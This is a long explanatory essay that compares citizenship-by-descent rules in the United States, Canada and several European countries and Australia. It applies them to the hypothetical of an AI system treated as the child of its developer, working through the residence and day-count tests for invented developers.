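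The father in *Morales-Santana* could not pass on his citizenship partly because he took a job abroad. José Morales was born in March 1900 in Puerto Rico, which counts as part of the United States for these rules. According to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, he left 20 days before he turned 19 to work for the South Porto Rico Sugar Company in the Dominican Republic. His son was born there in 1962, when the law required ten years in the United States, including five after the age of 14. Morales had almost 19 years in total, but was 20 days short of the five after 14.

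In *Morales-Santana v. Lynch*, the son's lawyers argued to the appeals court that a 20-day gap was too small to matter and that the sugar company was effectively part of the government because it was American-owned. The Supreme Court still treated the father as having missed the requirement. The son won on the principle but did not become a citizen, because the Court lengthened the period for mothers instead of shortening it for fathers.

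Congress has sometimes made private or commercial employment count. Section 1403 makes a child born in Panama a citizen if either parent was an American working there for the United States government or the Panama Railroad Company. It doesn't require the parent to have spent any minimum time in the United States. Congress named the company separately even though the government owned it.

The Nationality Act of 1940 went further by requiring a citizen with a foreign spouse to have lived in the United States for ten years, five of them after turning 16, to pass citizenship to a child born abroad. The child then had to live there for five years between the ages of 13 and 21 or lose citizenship. Congress waived the child's residence requirement if the American parent was abroad mainly to work for the government or for a genuine American organisation, including a scientific or commercial one.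 The organisation had to have its main office in the United States and pay the parent substantial compensation.

An engineer posted to London by an American AI company would fit that description closely, but the exemption would have helped only the child, because the parent still needed the full ten years of residence and a posting abroad did not count towards them. Section 1401 has no equivalent for employees of private organisations.

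The requirements for a child of one citizen and one foreigner have changed several times. This table is based on the Immigrant Legal Resource Center's chart and leaves out special rules for military families.

| Date of birth abroad | Citizen parent's time in the country before the birth | Retention condition for the child |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 May 1934 | Any residence | No |
| May 1934 to January 1941 | Any residence | Yes |
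| January 1941 to 23 December 1952 | Ten years' residence, five after age 16 | Yes |
| 24 December 1952 to 13 November 1986 | Ten years' presence, five after age 14 | No longer |
| From 14 November 1986 | Five years' presence, two after age 14 | No |

In *Rogers v. Bellei* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that some citizens born abroad had to live in the United States to keep their citizenship. Congress repealed the last such rule in 1978, so an AI system that became a citizen at birth would not have to move to the United States later to remain a citizen.

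The 1986 change cut the parent's total from ten years to five, and the part after age 14 from five years to two. It applied only to births from 14 November 1986. A parent who had spent seven years in the country could pass on citizenship to a baby born that day, but not to one born the day before. The Center's charts from February 2026 show the same periods, and no later amendment seems to have changed them. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on birthright citizenship concerned births inside the United States.

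### Two developers

Martin was born in Ohio and moved to Berlin when he was 12. At 18 he returned to the United States for a four-year degree, spending nine months of each year on campus and the summers in Germany. He has lived in Berlin since graduating and finished an AI system there at 29.

He passes easily. His childhood gives him 12 years, and his degree gives him another three, all after he turned 14. But if he had dropped out after two academic years, he would have had only 18 months after turning 14. The system would not be a citizen, even though he would have spent more than 13 years in the country.

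Anita was born in Singapore to an American mother who grew up in Oregon and a Singaporean father. She is an American citizen through her mother. Every summer from the age of 6 to 17, she spent 56 days with her grandparents in Portland, a total of 672 days. She later worked for six years in the London office of an American AI laboratory, where she completed a system.

Five years is about 1,826 days, so Anita is about 1,154 days short. She also fails the requirement for time after age 14. If her birthday falls before the summer, only her last four visits count towards it, giving her 224 of the roughly 730 days she needs.

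If she had spent those six years in London working for the American government, she would pass:

| | Required | Martin | Anita, private laboratory | Anita, government service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total days | 1,826 | about 5,480 | 672 | about 2,863 |
| Days after age 14 | 730 | about 1,095 | 224 | about 2,415 |
| Result | | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The two versions differ only in Anita's employer. She could have lived in London throughout, done the same work on the same street, and known as much about American life in one version as in the other.

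If the laboratory sent her to California on business for 30 days a year, she would need more than 38 years to make up the gap. If she moved there, she could make it up in about three years and two months, as long as she finished the system afterwards.

Anita's days in the country would not matter if she had instead built the system with an American who had once lived in Boston, and the law treated both as its parents. Paragraph (c) would then apply, and the co-developer's former home in Boston would be enough to satisfy it.

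### Proving the days

The family has to prove all this. USCIS suggests school transcripts, employment and tax records, leases, medical and vaccination records, and military records. Martin could send his Ohio school reports and his university transcript. Anita would find it harder to document even the 672 days she has, because a child staying with her grandparents has no lease, employment records or school transcripts from that time.

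Parents of a human child usually apply to an embassy or consulate for a Consular Report of Birth Abroad, which records that the child was a citizen from birth. According to the Congressional Research Service, an unmarried American father must also file a sworn statement about his time in the United States, his parentage and his support for the child. USCIS accepts a valid consular report or passport as evidence of citizenship, but its officers still check whether the holder properly acquired citizenship. If they doubt that the holder did, they can ask the State Department to cancel the document.

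If the parent's own citizenship is unclear, an officer must settle that before deciding on the child's, and may need to look at the grandparents. An officer dealing with Anita's system might therefore ask for her mother's school records from Oregon.

Good reasons for staying out of the United States rarely help a citizenship claim. Justia's *Madar v. United States Citizenship and Immigration Services* (2019) concerns a man born in communist Czechoslovakia in 1964. His grandmother was born in Ohio and moved to Czechoslovakia as a teenager. His father was born there in 1940, never lived in the United States, and did not know that his mother's birth in Ohio might make him a citizen.

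Madar argued that the law should treat his father as having been present in the United States, because the communist government would not let him leave. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected this argument. It assumed the father had remained a citizen but held that he could not pass citizenship to his son. CA3blog's *New opinion* noted that other appeals courts had also declined to create an exception out of fairness. USCIS describes the ruling as holding that only extraordinary circumstances, such as a government error that caused someone's citizenship to lapse, can make up for missing presence.

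The Immigrant Legal Resource Center explains that officials could excuse people for not meeting the old retention conditions if they had not known they were citizens, could not have complied, or had received wrong information from the government. But a developer whom a foreign government prevented from leaving would probably not be excused from the five-year requirement, even if she had planned to finish her system in Seattle.

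### Becoming a citizen after birth

A child who does not become a citizen at birth can still become one before turning 18. The two main routes suit a lone developer better than section 1401 does, because each requires only that "at least one parent" is a citizen. Both also cover adopted children who meet the immigration law's conditions.

Under Section 1431 of the U.S. Code, a child who comes to live in the United States automatically becomes a citizen when the child is under 18, has permanent resident status, and lives in the country in the legal and physical custody of the citizen parent. The parent needs no minimum time in the United States before the birth, so Anita could move to Chicago with a human child without having to count her summers in the country.

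The developer would have more trouble with an AI system. It would need permanent residence, but no visa category exists for software. An official would also have to decide what counts as physical custody of an AI system. Keeping the server that holds its weights might qualify, but renting space in someone else's data centre might not.

Congress has relaxed the residence rule for some families. In 2019, USCIS stopped treating the children of soldiers and government employees stationed abroad as residents of the United States under this rule. Congress largely reversed that change in 2020 for children who already have permanent resident status. It made no similar exception for employees of private laboratories.

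Section 1433 lets a citizen parent apply for the naturalisation of a child who lives abroad if the parent has five years of physical presence in the United States, including two after the age of 14. Unlike section 1401(g), it does not require those years to come before the birth. Anita could finish her system in London, spend the missing 1,154 days in the United States afterwards, and apply once she and the system were living abroad again.

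If Anita has too few days in the country, the U.S. Code allows the family to rely on her own citizen parent, who must meet the same five-year and two-year requirements. Anita's mother grew up in Oregon and meets them, so the system could in effect become a citizen through her. Its citizenship would begin only when the process was complete, and Anita would have to apply before the system turned 18, which would be in 2044 for a system built in 2026.

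The child must also be in the United States temporarily, after a lawful admission, and must normally take an oath of allegiance there. Officials generally waive the oath for children under 14, according to Congressional Research Service guidance. A human child can meet these requirements on a visitor visa. Copying an AI system's weights to a server in Nevada would probably not meet them, because immigration officers do not admit file transfers.

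## The Canadian test: who must show 1,095 days

To pass citizenship to a child born abroad, a Canadian parent has to show 1,095 days (three years) in Canada only if the parent was also born or adopted abroad. American law, by contrast, counts a parent's time in the country wherever the parent was born. If Canadian law treated developers as parents, a developer born in Canada could leave as an infant, build an AI system in Zurich forty years later and pass on citizenship without proving any time in Canada.

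### The duty to apply by 28

Canada's first citizenship statute, in force from 1947, already set a condition for keeping citizenship by descent. Kachulis and Perez-Leclerc (2025), in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-3*, explain that citizens by descent had to register a declaration between their 21st and 22nd birthdays or lose their citizenship. Parliament later extended the deadline to the 24th birthday and let people who were living in Canada on that day skip the declaration.

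The Citizenship Act of 1977 dropped this duty but created another for the second generation born abroad. Section 8 of the Act (Government of Canada, 2002) covered people born abroad after 14 February 1977 whose citizen parent was also a citizen by descent. They lost their citizenship at 28 unless they registered and applied to keep it. They also had to have lived in Canada for the year before applying or have otherwise established "a substantial connection with Canada".

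People living in Canada still had to apply to retain their citizenship before turning 28. Those who missed the deadline had no legal status in the country, according to the Government of Canada's manual for officials, *Retention of citizenship prior attaining 28 years old*. An official testified in March 2023 that some of them may have found out only when they renewed a passport (openparliament.ca, 2023). Almost 130 people had regained citizenship through discretionary grants since about 2014.

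### The first-generation limit and its replacement

Many people had never heard of the age-28 rule, and officials enforced it unevenly, according to The Conversation. On 17 April 2009 Parliament replaced it with a first-generation limit. Diane Finley, then the immigration minister, said the limit would ensure that citizens had a real connection to Canada. But the limit applied regardless of how long the parent had lived there.

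In December 2023 an Ontario court held the limit unconstitutional in *Bjorkquist* but delayed the effect of its ruling to give Parliament time to replace the law. The government did not appeal. Its first replacement bill, C-71, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

Meanwhile, the immigration department offered discretionary grants of citizenship, first in urgent cases from May 2024 and then to everyone affected by the limit from March 2025. Kachulis and Perez-Leclerc note that officials gave priority to children born since the ruling whose parent had spent 1,095 days in Canada, so the department was already using the new test nine months before it became law. The department had received just over 4,200 eligible applications by the end of July 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-3, An Act to Amend the Citizenship Act* (2025), a brief for a parliamentary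 committee.

Bill C-3 repeated the measures in C-71. It received royal assent on 20 November 2025 and came into force on 15 December. The table shows how the rules have treated a child born abroad to one citizen parent who was also born abroad and a citizen by descent. It leaves out families in government service.

| Child's date of birth | Rule before Bill C-3 | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 1977 to 16 April 1981 | Citizen, but lost it at 28 without a successful application | Citizen |
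| 17 April 1981 to 16 April 2009 | Citizen; Parliament repealed the age-28 rule in time | Citizen |
| 17 April 2009 to 14 December 2025 | Not a citizen | Citizen from birth |
| From 15 December 2025 | | Citizen if the parent had 1,095 days in Canada before the birth |

### Who became a citizen retroactively

Canada's Parliament backdated citizenship to birth for people born abroad before 15 December 2025 to a citizen parent, however many generations their family had lived abroad. It also restored citizenship to people who had lost it at 28, and included people whose parent, or parent and grandparent, would have benefited from the change but died before it. Those who became citizens this way can give up their citizenship through a simplified process.

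The department decided against applying the day count to earlier births because parents could not have known that they would need the days.

Under section 3(8), which Bill C-3 left unchanged, backdated citizenship creates no rights or duties under other laws for the period before the backdating rule first applied to the person. The Government of Canada's text also bars claims for damages against the government over that period. A legislature could backdate citizenship with the same limits for an AI system built in 2026 and recognised in 2040. The system would count as a citizen for all 14 years but could not sue the state for having treated it as property.

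### Which parents must show the days

Under section 3(3), a child born abroad since 15 December 2025 does not receive citizenship if every citizen parent was born abroad and falls into one of the listed categories, and none of them spent 1,095 days in Canada before the birth. The categories mainly cover citizens by descent and people who received citizenship through adoption. They do not include parents born in Canada.

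A parent who naturalised before the child's birth also does not need to show any days in Canada. The section identifies the parents it covers by the paragraph that made them citizens, and it omits paragraph (c), which covers ordinary grants. IRCC's *I’m a Canadian citizen, but my child was born outside Canada*, a help page from the federal immigration department, confirms this. If the parent received citizenship after the birth, the child does not automatically become a citizen, according to the Government of Canada's *Check if you may be a citizen*.

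An adult who naturalises has usually spent about three years in Canada, since the ordinary grant requires 1,095 days there in the five years before the application. A citizen's child needs only permanent residence and an application. A boy who naturalised at six and left at seven could therefore pass on citizenship to a system he built in Seoul thirty years later. A colleague who was a citizen by descent and had spent 1,000 days in Canada could not pass on citizenship to the system.

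If both parents are citizens born abroad, either one can meet the 1,095-day requirement, but they cannot combine their days. Two such developers with 600 days each would fail the test. A foreign co-developer's time in Canada would not count.

A lone developer would fit the Canadian wording better than the American. The basic rule requires only that "one of" the child's parents was a citizen, with no separate conditions for unmarried fathers. Since July 2020, a parent without a genetic or gestational link to the child has also been able to pass on citizenship. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide for Paper Applications for a Citizenship Certificate for Adults and Minors*, that parent must appear on the original birth certificate or on a birth record issued at the time. A developer would therefore need an official record, issued when the system was created, that named the developer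 as its parent.

The table compares the two countries' rules. The American column assumes that the five-year requirement applies, except in the last row.

| Developer's history | Canadian rule | American rule |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the country, left at age one | Passes without a count | Fails, with one year |
| Born elsewhere, lived there from 6 to 10, naturalised at 9 | Passes without a count | Fails, with four years |
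| Born abroad as a citizen, lived there from 5 to 9 | Passes, with about 1,461 days | Fails, with four years |
| Born abroad as a citizen, spent 972 days there at university | Fails by 123 days | Fails by about 854 days |
| Two citizens born abroad, one of whom lived there for a year | Fails, with about 365 days | Passes, because any residence is enough |

The Canadian test is easier to meet than the American one for most developers who work alone or with a foreigner. The American test may be easier for two citizens who were both born abroad.

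### Counting and proving the days

The days can fall at any time before the child's birth, according to *Bill C-3* (2025), the Department of Justice's statement on how the bill fits the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Unlike American law, the Act doesn't require some of the days to come after a certain age, so a parent can count time spent in Canada as a baby.

Until August 2026, the guide defined a day as any full or partial calendar day spent in Canada, whatever the reason for the stay. The department then deleted that definition. CIC News (2026), an immigration news site, found that the official form still contains a worked example in which a family visit to Niagara Falls from 21 to 28 June counts as eight days. The total is eight only if the arrival and departure days both count, so the method has probably not changed.

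The new forms list these kinds of evidence:

- employment and school records
- travel records, such as passports
- leases, mortgages and insurance records
- Canadian government records
- sworn statements from organisations that knew of the parent's time in Canada
- sworn statements from other people who knew of it.

Applicants can also send other proof, with contact details for someone who can verify it. Relatives, including grandparents and first cousins, cannot swear a statement. If a developer's only time in Canada was childhood holidays with family, this rule excludes the people most likely to remember the visits.

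### The developer born in Geneva

Léa was born in Geneva to a mother from Winnipeg and a Swiss father. She is a Canadian citizen by descent. She took a four-year degree in Montreal, spending 243 days in Canada each year, then returned to Geneva. She is now 34 and is building an AI system there alone.

| | Days |
|---|---|
| Four years at 243 days | 972 |
| Required | 1,095 |
| Shortfall | 123 |

If she finished the system tomorrow, it would not be a Canadian citizen. Her mother's childhood in Winnipeg would not help, because the count covers only the system's own parents. A developer born in Winnipeg would pass even if she had never gone back.

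Léa could begin with her old passports. If she spent nine childhood holidays of 14 days each with her grandparents, she already has another 126 days, which puts her three days over the requirement. She would still have to prove those days without her grandparents' sworn statements.

If she has no earlier visits, one long summer would be enough. Arriving on 1 June and leaving on 1 October gives exactly 123 days when both end days count. She could also make 25 working trips from Monday to Friday, for 125 days, though 24 trips would leave her three days short. The days must come before the birth, so the day she completes the system probably does not count. If she spent that summer in Canada and finished the system on 1 October, she would have 1,094 days. Finishing it on 2 October would give her 1,095.

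Once the system exists, she can no longer meet the test for it, because the Act counts only days "before the person's birth". A second system would qualify if it were finished after she had spent 123 more days in Canada. The American naturalisation route for children living abroad also counts a parent's days after the birth, and sometimes a grandparent's.

### Government service abroad

The 1,095-day requirement does not apply to a child whose parent is working abroad for the Canadian Armed Forces, the federal public administration or a provincial public service when the child is born, unless the parent was hired locally. The exemption also covers the next generation, so a citizen whose parent held such a job when the citizen was born can pass on citizenship without meeting the requirement.

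Léa would therefore be exempt if her mother had been a diplomat posted from Ottawa to Canada's mission in Geneva when Léa was born. If the mission had hired her mother in Geneva as a local employee, Léa would need the full 1,095 days. She would also need them if her mother had worked for the World Health Organization, although American law credits work at some international organisations.

American law counts a parent's years of government service toward the parent's days in the country. Canada instead waives the test, but only if the parent or grandparent held the government job on the relevant date. A developer whom the federal government posted to Geneva a week before her system was finished would therefore be exempt, while one who resigned a week before her system was finished, after twenty years of postings, would still have to meet the test.

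### Adopted children

The minister must grant citizenship on application to a child adopted abroad if the adoption was in the child's best interests, created a genuine parent-child relationship, followed the applicable laws, and was not mainly a way to obtain immigration status or citizenship. For any adoption since 15 December 2025, a parent who was born or adopted abroad must also have spent 1,095 days in Canada.

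For these families, the days are counted up to the adoption instead of the birth. If the law did not treat Léa as her system's parent but allowed her to adopt it, she could finish the system, spend a summer in Canada and adopt it in the autumn. An official would probably suspect her of adopting it for the citizenship, which is a ground for refusal.

The rules can also treat adopted siblings differently. Suppose a couple in Regina adopt two children from abroad. The daughter gets citizenship through the adoption grant, while the son becomes a permanent resident and then naturalises. If both later have children abroad, only she must show 1,095 days. Growing up in Regina would give her far more days than she needs, but she would still have to prove them. In 2024 a Senate committee asked the government to look into possible inequities for the children of people adopted from abroad.

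### The stricter test that Parliament rejected

The Conservatives opposed the bill from the start. The Government of Canada's *Legislative Summaries* (2025) record that they wanted police checks and a different connection test, while the Liberals, the Bloc Québécois and the New Democrats spoke in favour. In October 2025 the House of Commons immigration committee nevertheless adopted several stricter conditions, set out in its report, *Bill C-3, An Act to amend the Citizenship Act (2025)* (2025). These would have required the parent's 1,095 days to fall within five consecutive years. Adults claiming citizenship by descent would also have faced a security assessment and, if under 55, tests of language and of knowledge about Canada.

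The Conservative member Michelle Rempel Garner argued that the five-year period would match the rules for immigrants. Salma Zahid, a Liberal, replied that requiring language and knowledge tests for some citizens by birthright and not others would create "two tiers of Canadians", as rdnewsNOW reported. The department wrote in its brief that most people covered by the future rules would be babies when their parents applied.

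Léa would be much worse off if the 1,095 days had to fall within five years. Her degree gave her 972 days within four years, but neither her childhood holidays nor a summer in Canada at 34 would fall in the same five years. She would have to start again and spend about three of the next five years in Canada.

The committee's language test would have excluded anyone aged 18 to 54 who lacked adequate English or French, but its wording didn't say when officials should check. Read literally, it could have made a baby a citizen and then taken that citizenship away on the child's 18th birthday, much as the old rule took it away at 28.

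The government side had these changes reversed in the House, over objections from Conservative and Bloc members (openparliament.ca, 2025). A senator proposed requiring the 1,095 days to fall within the past five years (Senate of Canada debates), but the final Act does not include that limit.

### Applications since the change

Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated in December 2024 that the earlier bill would lead 115,000 people to claim citizenship over five years, at a cost of $20.8 million. The immigration department expected tens of thousands, with no surge. It based this on the 2009 changes, after which it received fewer than 2,400 applications in each of the first three years.

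The department was wrong about the surge. *Americans face major delays in claiming Canadian citizenship* (Percival, 2026) reported that 139,200 people were waiting for a decision on a citizenship certificate by November 2026, more than three times as many as when the law changed. The expected wait had risen from five months in May 2025 to 35 months. Those figures include people who would have qualified under the old law, so they do not show how many people the bill affected.

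Approvals under the new rules are much lower. There were 4,075 by the end of March 2026, including 1,955 for people from the United States (Carbonaro, 2026, *Thousands more Americans become Canadian as applications surge*), and more than 6,100 by August (Otis, 2026, *More than 6,000 granted Canadian citizenship proof under new rules*).

These numbers provide little information about the 1,095-day test, because people born before 15 December 2025 do not have to meet it. The oldest child subject to the test was eight months old in August 2026.

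In June 2026 the department told 100 people to surrender their citizenship certificates because their documents might be insufficient, and later blamed "unclear" guidance, according to Global News' *Ottawa blames ‘unclear’ guidance for ‘Lost Canadian’ citizenship recalls*. Within about a week it had told a few of them that their claims were valid after all, CP24 reported in *Ottawa reverses order to surrender some 'lost Canadian' citizenship certificates* (2026).

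No lawsuit challenging the 1,095-day test itself appears to be public. The Department of Justice has identified one possible argument against it. Before 1977, a Canadian woman married to a foreigner could not pass on citizenship to a child born abroad. Parliament gave many of those children citizenship in 2009, but by then they were adults who were less likely to have lived in Canada, so they may find it harder to prove 1,095 days there. The department considers the test constitutional because the rule is clear and suits its purpose.

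### Grants for those who fail

A child who does not qualify for citizenship at birth can still receive it through a grant, which takes effect from the date it is made. The simplest route is for a citizen's minor child to become a permanent resident. The minister must then grant citizenship on application, and neither the child nor the parent needs to have spent a minimum time in Canada. An adult must have spent 1,095 days in Canada in the previous five years, meet any tax-filing requirements and, if under 55, pass language and knowledge tests. An AI system would first need permanent residence, the same obstacle it would face in the United States.

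Stateless children have a separate route under section 5(5). The Government of Canada's text requires the applicant to be under 23, to have always been stateless and to have no convictions for certain security offences. The applicant must also have a "birth parent" who was a citizen and have spent 1,095 of roughly the previous 1,461 days in Canada. Léa's system might well be stateless, but she would have to persuade an official that a developer can be a birth parent and show that the system had been physically present in Canada, perhaps on a server.

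Section 5(4) is more flexible. It lets the minister grant citizenship to "any person" to relieve statelessness or unusual hardship, or to reward services of exceptional value to Canada, even if that person has no Canadian parent, was not born in Canada and has never lived there. If Canadian law recognised an AI system as a person, the minister could choose whether to use this power for one that had, say, designed a vaccine for Canadian hospitals, regardless of who had built it or where they had lived.

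A grant of citizenship can leave a family better off in the next generation than citizenship by descent would. Suppose Léa has a human daughter in Geneva before making up her 123 days. The daughter is not a citizen at birth, but later becomes a permanent resident and receives a grant as a citizen's minor child. As a naturalised citizen, she can pass citizenship to children born abroad without any day count. If Léa had made up the days before the birth, her daughter would have been a citizen by descent and would need 1,095 days of her own to do the same.

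## Limits in other countries and the treaty rules against statelessness

American and Canadian law both count a parent's days in the country. Other countries look at how the parent became a citizen, where the parent lives when the child is born, whether the family registers the child in time, or whether the child has another nationality. The last test matters most for an AI system, which would probably have no other nationality.

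Suppose a developer, Rafael, was born in São Paulo in 2002 and is a Brazilian citizen. Through his mother, he is also a citizen of the country where she was born and grew up. She has been a citizen of both countries since birth. Rafael has never lived in his mother's country and has visited it only on short holidays. In June 2026 he finishes an AI system in São Paulo, working alone. The examples below treat each country in turn as his mother's and assume that its law accepts him as the system's parent.

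Brazil gives citizenship to almost everyone born there, so a human child of Rafael's would be Brazilian. The system would be Brazilian only if Brazil also recognised it as a person born there.

### Two kinds of British citizen

Section 14 of the *British Nationality Act 1981* lists the people who are citizens "by descent", mostly those born abroad who got citizenship through a parent. All other citizens, including people who naturalised, are citizens "otherwise than by descent", and only they automatically pass citizenship to a child born abroad. According to the government's *Guide MN1* (2026), citizenship therefore passes automatically to one generation born abroad. The main exception is for parents whom the government recruited in the United Kingdom and posted overseas.

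Rafael is British by descent, so his system is not automatically British. Moving to Britain would not change this, because a citizen by descent cannot register or naturalise as a citizen "otherwise than by descent". A Brazilian colleague who moved to Leeds, naturalised and then returned to Brazil could pass on citizenship to a system built in São Paulo.

Rafael could still apply to register the system while it was under 18. Under section 3 of the Act, *Acquisition by registration*, the family has a right to registration if it meets three conditions:

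- the parent was British by descent when the child was born
- one of the parent's own parents was British otherwise than by descent
- the parent spent a three-year period in the United Kingdom or a qualifying overseas territory before the birth, with no more than 270 days away.

*Guide MN1* gives the example of a woman born in France in 1970 who lived in the United Kingdom from September 1989 to September 1992. Her child, born in France in 2009, can register.

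About 825 days in Britain are enough to meet the British test, but they must all fall within one three-year period, so a parent cannot add up scattered visits. Léa, the developer from Geneva, would fail this test as well as the Canadian one if she had spent her 243 university days a year in Britain, because she would have been away for about 366 days in any three-year period. One more summer at the age of 34 would let her meet the Canadian test but not the British one.

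Rafael has not lived in Britain for three years, so he fails the Act's residence condition. But the Act drops that condition for a child "born stateless". If Brazil did not recognise the system as a person, the system would have no nationality at birth, and Rafael could register it without ever having lived in Britain.

A system registered in this way would be British by descent. A family that moves to the United Kingdom can instead use section 3(5), which normally requires the child and both parents to have been in the country for the three years before the application, with the same allowance for absences. The child then becomes a citizen otherwise than by descent. An AI system would have to prove its own presence in the country, as with Canada's grant for stateless children.

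### Registration in Germany and Ireland

Section 4(4) of Germany's Nationality Act, in the English translation on Legislationline, denies citizenship to a child born abroad if the German parent was born abroad after 31 December 1999 and ordinarily lives abroad, unless the child would otherwise become stateless. If both parents are German, the rule applies only if both were born abroad after 1999, according to the German foreign office (Auswärtiges Amt). The oldest parents the rule can affect are 26, so it has only recently begun to matter.

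Parents can avoid the limit by applying within a year of the birth to have it recorded in a German register. The child is then German from birth. Rafael would have until June 2027 to apply.

The rule depends on where the parent lives when the child is born. According to the German Missions in Canada, it makes no difference why the parent lives abroad or for how long, and keeping a registered address in Germany does not help. Presumably, a short stay in Germany can be enough if the parent has really moved there. If Rafael had made his home in Berlin in the spring of 2026 and finished the system remotely on computers in São Paulo, the system would have been German automatically.

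Ireland requires only registration. Under the Irish Nationality and Citizenship Act 1956, a child born outside the island of Ireland to a citizen who was also born outside it becomes a citizen only when the family enters the birth in the Foreign Births Register. Citizenship starts on the date of registration. There is no deadline, so Rafael could register his system in 2026 or in 2050.

The timing of registration matters more for later generations. If Rafael's mother had also been born abroad, he would have needed to register his own birth before he finished the system. A family that registers each generation before the next is born can pass on Irish citizenship indefinitely, even if none of them ever lives in Ireland.

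### Two years in Australia

Australian citizenship by descent requires an application. Section 16(2) of the Australian Citizenship Act, quoted in CPE Migration's *Australian Citizenship by Descent*, makes a person born abroad to a citizen parent eligible to apply. If the parent is also a citizen by descent, the parent must have spent at least two years lawfully in Australia before the application.

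Time in Australia counts up to the application, so Rafael could finish his system first, then spend two years in Sydney and apply. Australia also drops the two-year condition for applicants who have never had any nationality, so Rafael would not need to go there if his system were stateless.

Australian law is also relatively open about who counts as a parent. In *H v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship* (2010), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a "parent" under section 16(2) had to be genetically related to the child. It held that the word has its ordinary meaning and left a tribunal to decide what that is. A developer would therefore not face the blood-relationship condition that American law sets for unmarried fathers. But people who call an engineer the parent of a program usually mean it figuratively, and a tribunal would probably conclude that the ordinary meaning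 does not include that use.

### Italy's 2025 reform

Until 2025 Italian citizens could pass on citizenship without any limit on the number of generations born abroad. More than 16.5 million people emigrated between 1876 and 1925, and the government estimated that over 60 million people of Italian descent were living abroad by 2025. In March of that year it issued an emergency decree, which Parliament converted into law in May. The new article 3-bis of the citizenship law treats a person who was born abroad and has another citizenship as never having been Italian, unless one of these conditions applies:

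- the person applied for recognition by 27 March 2025, or by then had an appointment to apply
- a parent or grandparent has only Italian citizenship, or had only Italian citizenship at death
- a parent lived in Italy for at least two continuous years after becoming a citizen and before the child's birth.

Rafael remains Italian because his mother lived in Italy for more than two years before he was born. His system would not qualify for Italian citizenship if it were also Brazilian, since Rafael has never lived in Italy and both he and his mother have two citizenships. If his mother had only Italian citizenship, the system would be Italian from birth.

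Rafael could still make a declaration. A parent who has been Italian since birth can obtain citizenship for a minor child by making one within three years of the birth. The deadline was one year until a budget law extended it at the end of 2025.

None of this would be necessary if the system were stateless, because Article 3-bis applies only to people who have another citizenship. A stateless system built by Rafael would be Italian from birth under the older rule.

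The article also applies to people born before the decree. Eight Venezuelans challenged this in a Turin court. They traced their claim to a man born in the city in 1837 and had filed it on 28 March 2025, one day too late. The Corte costituzionale, Italy's constitutional court, rejected the challenge in *Sentenza 63/2026* (2026). It accepted that the law was retroactive but did not consider it a revocation of citizenship, because no authority had ever confirmed that the people affected were Italian. It also held that citizenship should reflect a real connection to the national community, and that applying the limit only to future births would have left the existing problem almost unchanged.

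*Cittadinanza iure sanguinis e diritto dell'Unione*, an article in an Italian journal of EU law, criticises the distinction between confirmed and unconfirmed status and the lack of any individual examination. The Corte costituzionale still considers its ruling correct, but it has since asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether EU law allows article 3-bis, in *Ordinanza 147/2026*, published in July 2026. It suspended the pending cases until that court answers.

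The Italian court's reasoning would make backdated citizenship less secure for an AI system. Suppose an Italian court recognised a system as a person in 2040 and held that the system had been a citizen since 2026. Other systems of the same age would have the same claim, but no authority would have confirmed it. Parliament could probably declare that they had never been citizens, without considering what each would lose.

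### Losing citizenship by living abroad

The Netherlands sets no generational limit, so Rafael's system would be Dutch from birth. But adults who have another nationality lose Dutch nationality after living outside the Kingdom of the Netherlands and the European Union for 13 consecutive years. Getting a new Dutch passport or identity card restarts the period, which was ten years until April 2022. With some exceptions, a parent's loss also ends the Dutch nationality of minor children. If Rafael never applied for a Dutch document, he would lose his Dutch nationality in 2033, 13 years after turning 18. His system, then seven years old, could lose it too if it were also Brazilian. Dutch law does not apply this rule to anyone it would leave stateless.

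The EU court considered the Dutch rule in *Tjebbes* in 2019. Four people had lost their nationality under the ten-year version, one of them as a minor because her mother had lost hers. The court accepted that a state may require a genuine link with its citizens and withdraw nationality when that link is missing. But losing a member state's nationality can also end EU citizenship, so national authorities and courts must be able to check whether the consequences for the individual are proportionate. Italy's Constitutional Court notes that those consequences cannot be hypothetical.

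For a human, the check might cover whether the person could still live near relatives or keep a job in the EU. A system that had only run on Brazilian servers would have trouble showing a comparable loss. One that had worked for a hospital in Rotterdam might have a better case if it would have to stop that work without EU citizenship.

Denmark withdraws citizenship at 22 from people who were born abroad and have never lived in the country or stayed there in a way that shows a connection, unless they would become stateless. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that those affected must have a reasonable time to request an individual review of their case, and must be able to keep their citizenship or regain it retroactively where appropriate.

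Under the Danish rule, Rafael would have lost his citizenship when he turned 22 in 2024, unless he had successfully applied to keep it. He would then have had no Danish citizenship to pass on when he finished his system two years later.

### One developer under seven laws

The table assumes that Rafael did not apply to keep Danish citizenship.

| His mother's country | If the system is also Brazilian | If the system has no other nationality |
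|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Fails | Passes if registered before 18 |
| Germany | Passes if registered within a year | Passes automatically |
| Australia | Fails until Rafael has spent two years there | Passes on application |
| Italy | Passes if he makes a declaration within three years | Passes automatically |
| Ireland | Passes once registered | Passes once registered |
| Netherlands | Passes automatically but could lose citizenship later | Passes automatically |
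| Denmark | Fails, because he is no longer a citizen | Fails for the same reason |

He would fail the American and Canadian tests in both cases, because neither country waives its residence requirement for a parent whose child would otherwise be stateless. Both countries offer the child only later routes to citizenship.

In Britain, Germany, Australia and Italy, the system is more likely to qualify for citizenship if it has no other nationality. Legislators wrote these exceptions for a small number of human children, most of whom would otherwise have no citizenship. Most AI systems would be stateless until other countries also began to recognise them as persons. If Germany recognised AI systems before any other country, its generational limit would exclude almost none of the systems that German citizens built abroad. The limit would begin to have much effect only once the countries where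 the systems were built gave them citizenship too.

### What the treaties require

The main treaty is the 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness. Brazil, Canada and all seven countries in the table have joined it, but the United States has not. The country of birth has the first duty. Under article 1, a member state must give its nationality to a person born in its territory who would otherwise be stateless, either at birth or on application.

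Article 4 covers people born outside the territory of any member state. If one parent was a citizen of a member state when they were born and they would otherwise be stateless, that state must give them its nationality. It can do so automatically or on application. If it requires an application, it may impose only these conditions:

- an age limit, which cannot be lower than 23
- up to three years' residence in the country immediately before the application
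- no conviction for an offence against national security
- having always been stateless.

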